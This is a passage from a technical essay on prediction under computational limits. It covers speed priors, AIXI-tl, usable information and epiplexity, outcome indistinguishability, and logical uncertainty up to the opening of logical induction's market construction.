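where D grows at most in proportion to log n. For Solomonoff's predictor the same formula holds with a D that stays below a constant. When the data are so noisy that L grows in proportion to n, the S_Kt predictor's excess is at most of the order of √(n log n), against √n for Solomonoff's. In both cases the average excess per prediction goes to zero.

The argument fails for Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, because S_Fast counts the input bits twice. A string of n fair coin flips has true probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the proof only guarantees that S_Fast gives it about 2⁻²ⁿ. That allows a regret of one bit per flip, so the proof guarantees nothing useful here. For deterministic sequences generated in polynomial time, the double counting adds only a constant, and S_Fast also makes at most logarithmically many errors. Filan and colleagues suspected that S_Fast has no comparable bound for chance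 processes.

The bounds also become vacuous for very slow hypotheses. If a program's running time doubles with every symbol, its weight halves with every symbol. The bound then allows the predictor to lose about one bit per symbol, which is no better than the loss of an agent that always answers "one half".

### What the predictors cost to run

After k phases of FAST, the programs that have not yet contributed to S_Fast(x) can add at most 2⁻ᵏ to it, so the user knows when the estimate is good enough. Nobody can know this with Solomonoff's mixture. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares priors by how much further compression they lead a searcher to expect. It finds that the speed prior is the most conservative, because under this prior the best compression found so far is probably about as good as it will get.

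Knowing when to stop does not make the calculation short. The probability S_Fast(x) can be as low as roughly 2⁻²ⁿ for a string of n bits, so the search may need a little over 2n phases, and the first k phases take about k·2ᵏ⁺¹ steps. To estimate the probability of such a 20-bit string to within 50 per cent, a machine that carries out a trillion steps per second needs about six minutes. For a 40-bit string it needs about 25 million years. (These figures leave out polynomial factors, which would make them larger.)

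S_Kt is far worse. Because it counts length only once, the many long programs that FAST has not yet reached could together contribute almost 1/k after k phases, rather than 2⁻ᵏ. A probability near 2⁻²⁰ then calls for about four million phases, and the number of steps is around 2 to the power of four million. The prior with the better loss bound is thus the harder one to compute. Filan and colleagues prove the following limits on the time needed to approximate each prior:

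| Prior | Any string of length n | Along a sequence generated in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | At most exponential, but not polynomial | Polynomial |
| S_Kt | At most doubly exponential, but not polynomial | At most exponential |

The proof that neither prior is computable in polynomial time adds a time limit to Putnam's diagonal construction. If some program could approximate S_Kt in polynomial time, we could also generate in polynomial time a sequence that the program predicts wrongly at every step. But the loss bound allows only logarithmically many errors on any sequence generated in polynomial time. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence in a class of this kind must therefore lie outside the class.

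The polynomial entry in the table is less practical than it looks. If a program of length |p| generates the sequence in n² steps, the method in the proof needs on the order of n⁶ log n steps to compare the two possible next bits, multiplied by a constant that includes 2^(2|p|). For the generator with its seed, that factor is 2²²⁵⁶. The result doesn't threaten cryptography, because the polynomial describes only how the number of steps grows with the length of the stream for a fixed program, and the search through the seeds is in the constant.

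Quantum computers might help somewhat. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a quantum algorithm for the speed prior with a quadratic speed-up, which halves the exponent in the running time. A second algorithm is exponentially faster than the ordinary method but gives a cruder approximation. The probabilities it estimates are often so small that the error exceeds them unless one runs a great many trials.

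### The hard cut-off in AIXI-tl

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. It uses a universal mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected future reward. AIXI-tl is a computable version with a limit t on running time and a limit l on program length. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it as AIXI restricted to hypotheses within these limits, and says it needs only an "unphysically large finite computer".

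*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the construction, begins with a mixture of this kind. Evaluating the mixture requires running up to 2ˡ programs for t steps each. To choose an action, the agent must then consider every sequence of actions and observations up to its planning horizon. In chess, this mixture yields an agent guaranteed to beat any player who searches by brute force in time t, but such players are very weak.

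AIXI-tl proper therefore puts the limits on programs that choose actions, rather than on hypotheses about the world. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring. Before it starts acting, the agent checks every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it has proved never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program of at most l bits for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. If a program runs out of time, the agent stops it and counts its estimate as zero for that cycle, but the program's action can still be chosen in a later one.

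Measured by these claims, the resulting agent does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. It takes about 2ˡ·t steps per cycle, so each bit added to l doubles the number of steps. Checking the proofs takes even longer, on the order of 10³⁰⁷ steps if they can be up to 1,000 bits long. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the approach in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* offers a way to overcome the factor 2ˡ, but it requires an even larger one-off computation.

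Hutter illustrates the effect of the limits with a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that is secure only as long as nobody can factor a certain large number. AIXI has little to learn because the rule "factor the public key, then decrypt" is short, and AIXI has unlimited computation for the factoring. AIXI-tl could also decrypt the message if its preparation were long enough to find the factors, but that would take longer than any practical preparation.

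### A correct hypothesis just over the budget

Suppose an agent allows each hypothesis 2⁴⁰ steps per prediction, and the correct hypothesis is 50 bits long and needs 2⁴¹ steps. A mixture with a hard cut-off gives this hypothesis prior probability zero, and no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule. If no hypothesis within the limits predicts the data better than a coin flip would, the agent loses about one bit per symbol forever. Under S_Kt, needing 2⁴¹ steps instead of 2⁴⁰ halves the hypothesis's weight, which adds at most one bit to the predictor's total loss.

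This comparison makes the soft penalty look better than it is, because it assumes that somebody can compute S_Kt. An agent with a finite budget has to stop FAST after some phase k, so it leaves out every program whose length plus log running time exceeds k. If it stops at a phase that allows a 50-bit program exactly 2⁴⁰ steps, it misses the correct hypothesis, just as the agent with the hard cut-off does. To include that hypothesis, it must run one more phase, which roughly doubles the work. Doubling t in the hard cut-off would also double the work.

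The penalty does make better use of a given amount of computation. To cover both programs in the earlier example, the 50-bit one that needs 2⁶⁰ steps and the 90-bit one that needs 2¹⁰, a hard cut-off must allow programs of 90 bits and run times of 2⁶⁰ steps, which can take up to about 2¹⁵⁰ steps in all. FAST reaches both by phase 110, after about 2¹¹⁸ steps. That is about four billion times fewer, because FAST gives long programs less time than short ones.

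An advantage of a fixed limit is that it can also bound the predictor's own running time. Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. In Vovk's method, the user chooses in advance a polynomial limit on running time and a logarithmic limit on how much of a hypothesis's program is read. Vovk proved that some predictor then succeeds on every process within those limits and itself runs in polynomial time. That predictor can fail on processes that need more time than the chosen polynomial allows. S_Kt covers all polynomial limits, but no polynomial-time program can compute it.

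A lower weight also does not make a hypothesis usable. On a million bits of data, the year-per-bit generator starts only 45 bits behind its microsecond-per-bit counterpart, and if it is the correct one, the evidence soon outweighs this penalty. An agent that could evaluate S_Kt would then put nearly all its probability on a program that takes a year to produce the next bit.

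## The view that usefulness is relative to the observer's budget

Solomonoff's mixture and the speed priors assign weights to hypotheses, but they don't guarantee that the agent has enough compute to run the ones that end up with the most weight. Another approach builds the agent's compute budget into the measure of information, so that a string contains only as much information as a given observer can extract from it. A string generated with a secret key can then be predictable to an agent that has the key and random to one that doesn't. Neither agent is mistaken, because a series of coin flips is the best model available to the agent without the key, even though the string wasn't produced that way.

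### Usable information

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the entropy H(Y) of an unknown outcome Y is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor could achieve, even with unlimited computation. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers that loss, H(Y) − H(Y | X). In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use an opponent's encrypted messages to illustrate the problem with allowing unlimited computation. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt them.

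Xu and colleagues keep the definition but restrict the predictors. Let V be the class of predictors that an agent may use. Each predictor f in V takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and gives probabilities for the outcome. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V,

H_V(Y) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[∅](y) over all f in V,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

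The last quantity is the predictive V-information from X to Y. The definition requires that the agent can always ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information is the variance that a linear regression explains.

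For example, let X be two fair coin flips and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit. Now let V contain only predictors that look at the first flip. The first flip alone doesn't help to predict Y, so the V-information is zero. Suppose a clerk replaces the first flip with a 1 if the two flips differ and a 0 if they match. A predictor in V can now read Y directly, so the V-information is 1 bit. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem in Shannon's theory, no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. The clerk's replacement doesn't violate this theorem, because it increases the usable information but leaves the mutual information at 1 bit.

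Decryption does the same on a larger scale. With RSA and a known public key, the plain text and the encrypted text determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with anything we might predict, such as the topic of the message. But if V contains ordinary methods of analysing language, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the topic, and the decrypted text has much more.

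Decrypting the text in advance helps only if the predictors in V cannot decrypt it themselves. If, for every predictor f in V, the class also contained the predictor that decrypts the text and then applies f, decrypting in advance would add nothing. V-information can therefore increase only through computation that the agent could not have done within its limits at the time of the prediction. Someone else may have done that computation, or the agent may have done it earlier, when it had more time.

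V-information is asymmetric, unlike Shannon's mutual information. If h is a one-way function and V contains everything computable in polynomial time, X has far more V-information about h(X) than h(X) has about X.

An agent can estimate V-information from N samples by finding the predictors in V that do best on them. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

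4R + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where every log probability lies between −B and B, and R measures how well the predictors in V can fit pure noise in a sample of that size. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is larger for richer classes. Shannon's mutual information is much harder to estimate when the data have many dimensions. One popular estimator can never report more than the logarithm of the number of samples it handles at once, and another has a variance that grows exponentially with the true value.

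### Noise and structure under a time limit

V-entropy measures what remains unpredictable. It doesn't measure how much the observer had to learn to bring its losses down that far. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a way to measure both, which starts from the shortest description of the data in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns probabilities, and the second encodes the data with the program's help. Data to which the program gives probability p take about −log₂ p bits to encode, so the expected length of the second part is the program's expected log loss. Let X be the random source of the data. Among all programs that can draw samples and evaluate probabilities within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

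|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the expected value. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the source, S_T(X), and its expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X). Epiplexity stands for structure and time-bounded entropy for noise, both relative to the limit T.

Suppose the program for the coin that lands heads three times in four is 50 bits longer than the program for a fair coin. Over 1,000 tosses, the longer program saves about 189 bits of log loss, so it gives the shorter total description, and its extra 50 bits count as structure. Over 200 tosses, it would save only about 38 bits, so P* would be the fair-coin program and the epiplexity would not include the bias. This is why epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data.

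A longer time limit can't increase the sum of the two parts, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. Epiplexity alone rises when the extra time lets the observer use a more elaborate model, and falls when it lets the observer run a short but slow program, as happens with some cellular automata.

The program for a model with many learned parameters can either store the parameters, which makes it long, or contain instructions for training them, which makes it slow. Finzi and colleagues see this accounting as an advantage over V-information, which limits the time a predictor takes to run but ignores the time needed to find it.

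Their central theorem concerns pseudorandom strings. Let G be a generator that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits, and suppose that no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin flips by a margin of more than ε. For observers limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H_poly(output) ≤ n + c, and

S_poly(output) ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. The output therefore has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as a string of its length can have, and almost no structure. Its Shannon entropy is only k, because the seed determines everything. The table compares four sources of a million bits each, again on the assumption that a 128-bit seed is long enough to defeat the observer.

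| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal chances | 1 bit | A few bits | Small constant |
| Coin with a 3/4 chance of heads | About 811,000 bits | About 811,000 bits | Small constant |
| Fair coin | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Small constant |
| Generator with a random 128-bit seed | 128 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Small constant |

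The proof turns any program that compresses the output into a test that would expose the generator:

1. Suppose a fast program P saves t bits on some string, which means that it gives the string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Since probabilities add up to 1, there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings.
2. A string of n coin flips is therefore one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ.
3. Checking whether P saves t bits on a given string is itself a fast test. The generator's output can pass it with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε, or the test would tell the output from coin flips.
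4. Adding up these probabilities for t from 1 to n gives an expected saving of at most 1 + nε bits, so the entropy is nearly n.
5. The program for a fair coin already describes the output in n bits plus a constant. The shortest description can't exceed that total, and its second part uses up nearly n bits, so almost nothing is left for the first.

P can be any program of up to about n bits, so the generator must be secure even against tests with stored advice of that length.

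Levin's Kt measures the same output quite differently. A million bits from the microsecond-per-bit generator, whose code and seed fill 1,128 bits, have a Kt of at most about 1,158. For Kt, we can choose the program after seeing the string, so it can contain the right seed, whereas the same P* has to serve for all the seeds.

The theorem therefore applies only if we treat the seed as random. Suppose instead that the agent watches one particular stream from a seed it doesn't know. If X is only that stream, its shortest description is the generator with the seed written into it. The epiplexity is then about 1,128 bits and the time-bounded entropy is zero. The seed counts as structure, even though the agent has no feasible way to find it, because the definition limits how long P* may run but not how long it may take to find P*.

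The same difficulty affects the proof that sources with high epiplexity exist. Finzi and colleagues consider data consisting of a random input x and the value F(x) of a pseudorandom function with a fixed key. They show that for some keys, the program in the shortest description must be longer than roughly the logarithm of the length of the data. (Their argument covers almost every key once the keys are long.) That is a modest amount of structure, and a fast learner can't in general extract it from examples. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) raises a related objection. It describes epiplexity as a static measure of how much structure is available in principle, which leaves out what it takes to acquire that structure in a finite time, and offers its own account of this as a complement.

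### Why the order of prediction matters

The generator turns 128 random bits into a string with about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A deterministic function can never increase Shannon entropy, and it can increase time-bounded entropy only if it is hard to reverse. If a function is one-to-one and a short, fast program reverses it, an observer can compute the probability of an output by recovering the input and computing the input's probability. The total description then grows by little more than the length of the reversing program.

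Functions that are hard to undo also upset the rule that information doesn't depend on the order in which we learn things. In Shannon's theory,

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y),

so predicting X and then Y costs as much on average as predicting Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that match each n-bit string with exactly one other. Let X be a random n-bit string and let Y = f(X). Then

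H_poly(Y) + H_poly(X | Y) > H_poly(X) + H_poly(Y | X) + c·log₂ n

for any constant c, once n is large enough. Since both X and Y look like n coin flips, the difference comes from the conditional terms. Predicting Y from X is easy, because one can compute f. To predict X from Y, a program must assign probabilities to possible inputs, and by sampling from those probabilities we get a method of inverting f. The method succeeds as often as the average probability that the program gives to the right input. If no fast method succeeds more than once in a million attempts, that average is at most one in a million, and the program's expected log loss on X is at least about 20 bits.

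An agent can calculate the probability of a pair as P(x)·P(y | x) or as P(y)·P(x | y). By Bayes' theorem, the two products are equal. Suppose that n is 128 and that a fast model fits the forward direction perfectly. It assigns probability 2⁻¹²⁸ to every x and probability 1 to f(x) given x, so the forward product is 2⁻¹²⁸. To get the same product backwards, the model would have to assign probability 1 to the right x given f(x), which would mean inverting f. If its success rate at inverting f is at most one in a million, the forward product must be at least about a million times the backward one for some x. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that any polynomial-time model that fits the forward direction to within a small error violates Bayes' theorem by a factor that grows faster than any power of n.

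The model could restore coherence by predicting less accurately. If it treated X and Y as unrelated strings of coin flips, both products would be 2⁻²⁵⁶, but it would lose 128 bits on a prediction it could have made with certainty. A bounded agent sometimes cannot have both coherent probabilities and accurate predictions, and it has good reason to prefer accuracy. Finzi and colleagues borrow an illustration from the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever. A novelist can pick the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work backwards from the clues.

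Finzi and colleagues also ran two experiments on order. The first used rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and changes at every step according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. A cell becomes 1 if either its left neighbour is 1 or at least one of the other two cells is 1, but not both. Many researchers believe that rule 30 is easy to run forward and hard to run backward, though nobody has proved this. Finzi and colleagues applied the rule eight times to rows of various lengths, then trained some neural networks to predict the final row from the initial one and others to predict the initial row from the final one. The forward networks reached the lowest possible loss, while the backward networks remained above it at every length. This is what one would expect if rule 30 is hard to reverse, but it doesn't prove that it is, since another learning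 method might still succeed.

The second experiment used a large public collection of chess games. One set of networks was trained on the moves of each game followed by the final position, and the other on the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the networks have to guess how the game went from the position, while working out the position from the moves is simple bookkeeping. With small training budgets, the two orders gave similar results. With larger budgets, the position-first order had both more time-bounded entropy and more epiplexity, meaning that it left more unpredictable and also gave the networks more to learn.

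Finzi and colleagues then trained both sets of networks further on new tasks. The two sets did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the networks that had seen the position first were clearly more accurate at judging which side stood better and by how much. That fits the idea that they had learned more about chess positions, although one pair of orderings in one game is a narrow basis for a general claim. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

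### Predictions that no bounded test can refute

An observer's limits can also define when a model is good enough. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider predictors that give a probability for each individual case, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Each patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can observe the probability itself, and the process behind the outcomes, which they call Nature, may be fully deterministic. They ask instead whether anyone could tell the real outcomes from simulated ones. A real pair consists of a patient's file and the actual outcome. A simulated pair consists of a file and an outcome drawn at random with the predicted probability. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test A in the class,

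|Pr(A accepts a real pair) − Pr(A accepts a simulated pair)| ≤ ε.

Suppose it is already determined which half of the patients will survive, but no fast computation on their files can identify that half better than chance. A predictor that assigns each patient a 1/2 probability of survival then passes every fast test. If a coin toss decided each patient's survival instead, no bounded observer could tell the difference.

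Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of strictness, which they illustrate with a medical board that audits a predictor. At the first level, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the predictions for those patients. At the third, it can query the predictor about any patient, real or invented, and at the fourth, it can read the predictor's code.

The board can catch some errors only if it sees the predictions as well as the outcomes. Suppose the predictor gives half of the patients a 90 per cent chance of survival and the other half 10 per cent, when the true rates are 70 and 30 per cent. If the board sees only the outcomes, it finds that half of the patients survive, which matches the predictor's average forecast. If it also sees the predictions, it finds that patients who had a 90 per cent forecast and survived make up 35 per cent of the real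 pairs of forecast and outcome, but 45 per cent of the simulated pairs.

At the first two levels, if the tests are logic circuits with at most s components, some predictor circuit with on the order of s/ε² components passes all of them, however complicated Nature is. For tests that aren't given the predictions, a short argument shows why. The predictor starts by giving everyone a probability of 1/2. If some test still separates real pairs from simulated ones by more than ε, its responses indicate which way to correct the predictions. Shifting each prediction by at most ε that way reduces the average squared distance from Nature's probabilities by at least ε². The distance starts at no more than 1/4, so at most 1/(4ε²) corrections are possible, or 2,500 for ε = 0.01. Each correction builds one more test into the predictor.

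A bounded agent can therefore have a model that passes all the simple tests in such a class without using a correct hypothesis that takes a lot of computation. The guarantee weakens when the tests can query the predictor. For tests that make up to q queries, the bound Dwork and colleagues prove on the predictor's size includes q raised to a power on the order of 1/ε². They also show that, under plausible assumptions, the size needed at the top two levels can't be polynomial in both the size of the tests and 1/ε. They conclude that auditors of risk predictors should be able to query the program, because an audit based only on past predictions is much weaker.

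A predictor can pass every test in a class without being useful. If none of the tests use the files, a predictor that gives everyone the average survival rate passes, even if the files contain an obvious warning sign that would have improved the forecasts. A predictor that gives everyone 1/2 loses a full bit per patient. This may be because the outcomes cannot be computed or because the tests were weak.

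### Who chooses the class

Someone has to choose a class of predictors for V-information and a class of tests for outcome indistinguishability. Xu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it makes the assumptions explicit. A class that is too simple misses real relationships, and one that is too rich fits accidents of the sample. For an agent with a fixed budget, the obvious choice is every program that fits the budget, as in the definition of epiplexity. But nobody can search all those programs for the best one, so measuring epiplexity requires a smaller class. Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and offer two methods for measuring it.

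The first, prequential estimation, trains a network on the data piece by piece and records the log loss on each piece just before the network learns from it. It then subtracts the finished network's loss on the same piece and adds up the differences. Suppose the data come in four blocks, the recorded losses are 1,000, 700, 600 and 600 bits, and the finished network's loss is 600 bits on each block. The estimate is then 400 + 100 = 500 bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls immediately.

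This method is convenient but guarantees little. It subtracts the length of a code for the data given the network from the length of a code for the data and the network together. Both codes may be longer than necessary, so the difference may be too high or too low. The subtraction also assumes symmetry of information, which holds for Kolmogorov complexity, up to small terms, but fails under time limits. So even if both codes were as short as possible, there might be no program of the estimated length that produces the network within the budget.

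The second method, requential estimation, avoids both problems by constructing an actual code. A teacher network learns from the real data, and a student network learns from random samples from the teacher. Anyone who has the current student can reconstruct the next sample from a message about as long as the student's expected regret against the teacher on that sample. Together, these messages describe the finished student, and the time needed to replay the training is known. The method is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential one, and it can't show that the description is the shortest. An explicit code puts an upper limit on the total description length but not on the epiplexity, because the best program might divide the total differently between structure and noise.

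The two estimates often differ severalfold, and the prequential one is typically larger. Ranking similar datasets by either estimate gives much the same order, though Finzi and colleagues warn that this need not always happen. Using the requential method and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, they found the most structure in English web text, less in chess games and the least in small images, where more than 99 per cent of the information counted as random. Both methods consider only networks that training can produce within the budget, so a secret seed that no training could find doesn't count as structure. This makes the estimates closer than the definition to what an observer can extract.

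A drawback is that the result depends on the learner. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that prequential coding takes the learning algorithm as given, including the network's design, its initial settings and the training procedure. The result also depends on what the learner knows at the start. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a risk model can learn about crises from a deterministic simulator, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code.

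Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, also use the name epiplexity for the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden variables of its environment. They don't assume that this equals the time-limited measure, and they leave the choice of hidden variables to whoever designs a comparison. Mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to use the information, so an agent that merely stored an opponent's encrypted messages could score highly on their measure without being able to decrypt them. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend the time-limited measure when the hidden variables are unavailable.

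Some researchers have adapted the prequential estimate to guide training. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses it in small, illustrative experiments to measure what models can learn from data they generate for themselves. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) replaces the finished network's loss with the current network's loss, so that a trainer can choose data before training ends.

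Zhang and Levin (2026) introduced a faster substitute for epiplexity. It scores how evenly and strongly a simple fixed observer's predictions spread over the different dimensions of a network's internal representation. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, prove that two representations can have identical scores even though a simple classifier can sort the data perfectly using one and does no better than chance using the other. They also trained image networks with several versions of the score. Letting the observer see partly masked images instead of whole ones raised accuracy on a standard classification test from 3.19 to 7.02 per cent. A different objective made the representation far easier to predict, cutting an observer's error by about 84 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the masked version, but accuracy was only 3.30 per cent. These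 were short training runs with two repetitions each, and the proof concerns the substitute score rather than epiplexity. Even so, an agent with a particular question can't tell from such a score whether what it has learned will help.

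## The view that an agent can be uncertain about what its own hypotheses imply

An agent that cannot compute what a hypothesis implies may still have a fair idea of it. Some philosophers and logicians therefore let an agent assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished and use them to make predictions.

Suppose an agent is certain that tomorrow's weather will match the output of a program that takes a week to print either "rain" or "dry". The program starts with a quick, rough calculation, which agreed with the final result in nine out of ten past runs. If the rough result for tomorrow is rain, the agent can give rain a probability of 0.9. Its expected loss is about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an agent that treats the output as a coin flip. The agent can use the hypothesis even though it can't finish running the program in time. With the slow pseudorandom generator,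 no rough calculation helps, so the agent's probability for each bit it hasn't computed stays at one half.

### Probabilities that change through thought

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the sentence is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement logically implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Since a statement is never more probable than anything it implies, an agent that obeys the rules of probability must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

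The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950 and proposed weaker rules for limited reasoners. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes because someone has thought or calculated, without any new observation. He applied the idea to computer chess, where the rules and the position determine who wins with perfect play, but further analysis keeps changing the estimated probability.

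A LessWrong entry presents a puzzle for a bettor who assigns probability one half to the claim that the googolth (10¹⁰⁰th) digit of π is odd. Either "odd" or "even" is false, and a mathematical falsehood implies everything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. Since the bettor gives the false answer a probability of one half, a bet on the digit seems to be worth at least $500 million. But the argument relies on an implication that the bettor hasn't established. "If the digit is odd, I win a billion dollars" is a logical truth only if the digit is even, and the bettor doesn't know whether it is.

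The standard argument for the rules of probability concerns bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss, and under this argument an agent is irrational if someone could make a Dutch book against it. Suppose an agent doesn't know the last digit of the trillionth prime, which must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, as for every prime above 5. If it gives each digit a probability of 1/4, it would pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. The trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833, so a bookmaker who has computed it can sell the ticket without risk. The agent's loss was logically certain, so under the standard argument it is irrational for not knowing the digit.

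In 1967 Hacking proposed weakening this test. Roughly, an agent's probabilities have to be consistent only across the possibilities it has not yet ruled out, and it can rule out more by thinking. The agent with the ticket passes because, for all it knows, the digit could be 7. But an agent that gives 7 a probability of 0.97 and the other digits 0.01 each, for no reason, also passes. Garrabrant and colleagues object to proposals of this kind because relaxing the rules until somebody finds a proof leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

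Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, relax a different assumption by representing one state of mind with several sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of choice. In Stalnaker's example, the person could have one set for multiplying 43 by 37 and another for factoring 1591. As the person's attention shifts, further batches of obvious logical information become available.

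### Mercury's orbit and old evidence

Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and by the late nineteenth century astronomers had found that about 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. In November 1915 Einstein derived the missing amount from general relativity, and physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians have trouble explaining why. According to the standard definition, which Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, sets out, evidence E confirms a theory T for a person if and only if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). But astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades, so P(E) was already 1. In that case

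P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T),

and the evidence confirms nothing.

A logically omniscient Bayesian would not have this problem. It would have assigned a probability to general relativity, as to every other hypothesis, before anyone measured the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and would have raised that probability when the measurements came in. Physicists in 1915, however, did not yet know what the theory implied about Mercury.

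In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed relaxing logical omniscience so that the derivation itself could serve as evidence. Let D be the sentence "T implies E". Garber lets the agent be unsure about D while its probabilities still obey the usual rules, with the added requirement that T and D together make E certain. Suppose a physicist in 1915 gives general relativity a probability of 0.1. She thinks that if the theory is true, it will probably account for the anomaly, so she gives D a probability of 0.8 in that case. If the theory is false, an exact match would be a coincidence, and she gives it 0.05. When she sees the derivation, her probability for the theory becomes

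P(T | D) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

Garber's account explains how a calculation can confirm a theory, but it doesn't determine the numbers. Another physicist could satisfy the same rules with probabilities under which D leaves T where it was. The original problem also returns once the derivation is familiar. Physicists today are certain of D as well as E, yet they still regard Mercury's orbit as support for general relativity. (Whether an agent that cannot finish a derivation should update on an estimate of its result is a further question.)

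### How long the answers take

An agent can find out whether its guesses about calculations are any good by checking them against calculations that have since finished. How much this helps depends on how late the answers arrive. Let the environment be a program that outputs a bit for each number n. A predictor has to give a probability for the nth bit within a budget that grows so fast with n that each budget dwarfs the one before. Its score counts only the bits that the environment eventually outputs. The problem then has three levels of difficulty:

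| Level | When the environment's nth bit can be computed | What the predictor can know when it predicts that bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within the budget for bit n + 1 | Every earlier bit |
| 2 | After a finite time, perhaps many budgets later | Only the earlier bits that take little enough time |
| 3 | Perhaps never | As at level 2, but some of the missing bits may never arrive |

Mathematics belongs to level 3. A program can search for proofs and output 1 for each sentence it proves and 0 for each it disproves, but it will run forever on sentences that the axioms don't settle.

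Level 1 resembles ordinary prediction, and a known algorithm almost completely solves it. Level 2 is much harder, and at least one very desirable guarantee is attainable at level 1 but provably impossible at level 2. *Logical Induction* illustrates the difference with sentences that come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each batch depends on a single far-off digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. An agent that cannot compute the digit should give each sentence a probability of one half.

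Now suppose the agent uses a Bayesian mixture of two hypotheses with equal priors. Under one, each sentence is true with probability 1/2, and under the other with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. If all 100 sentences in the batch turn out to be true, the 0.99 hypothesis gains about 99 bits of evidence over the other. That leaves it at least 36 bits ahead, even if all 11 earlier sentences were false. The mixture then gives each sentence in the next batch a probability of almost 0.99.

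Suppose all 1,000 sentences in the next batch are false. If each answer arrived before the next prediction, the mixture would soon drop the 0.99 hypothesis, and the usual guarantee would keep its regret against the other hypothesis to at most 1 bit. But at level 2 the agent may have to make all 1,000 predictions before it gets the first answer. It then loses about 6,600 bits, while an agent that always answers "one half" loses 1,000. The guarantee fails because it requires the predictor to have seen every earlier outcome.

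### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method that copes with late answers and even with answers that never come. Scott Garrabrant, in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, traces the work back to 2013, when he wanted to know how to combine different probabilities for the same event. An agent might, for example, give different probabilities to two facts and then find that they are logically equivalent. The method treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market:

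1. For every sentence of a formal language there is a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which it will both buy and sell the share that day.
2. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems. On day n, for example, its list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
3. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. On day n, it must write its order within a number of steps that is polynomial in n.
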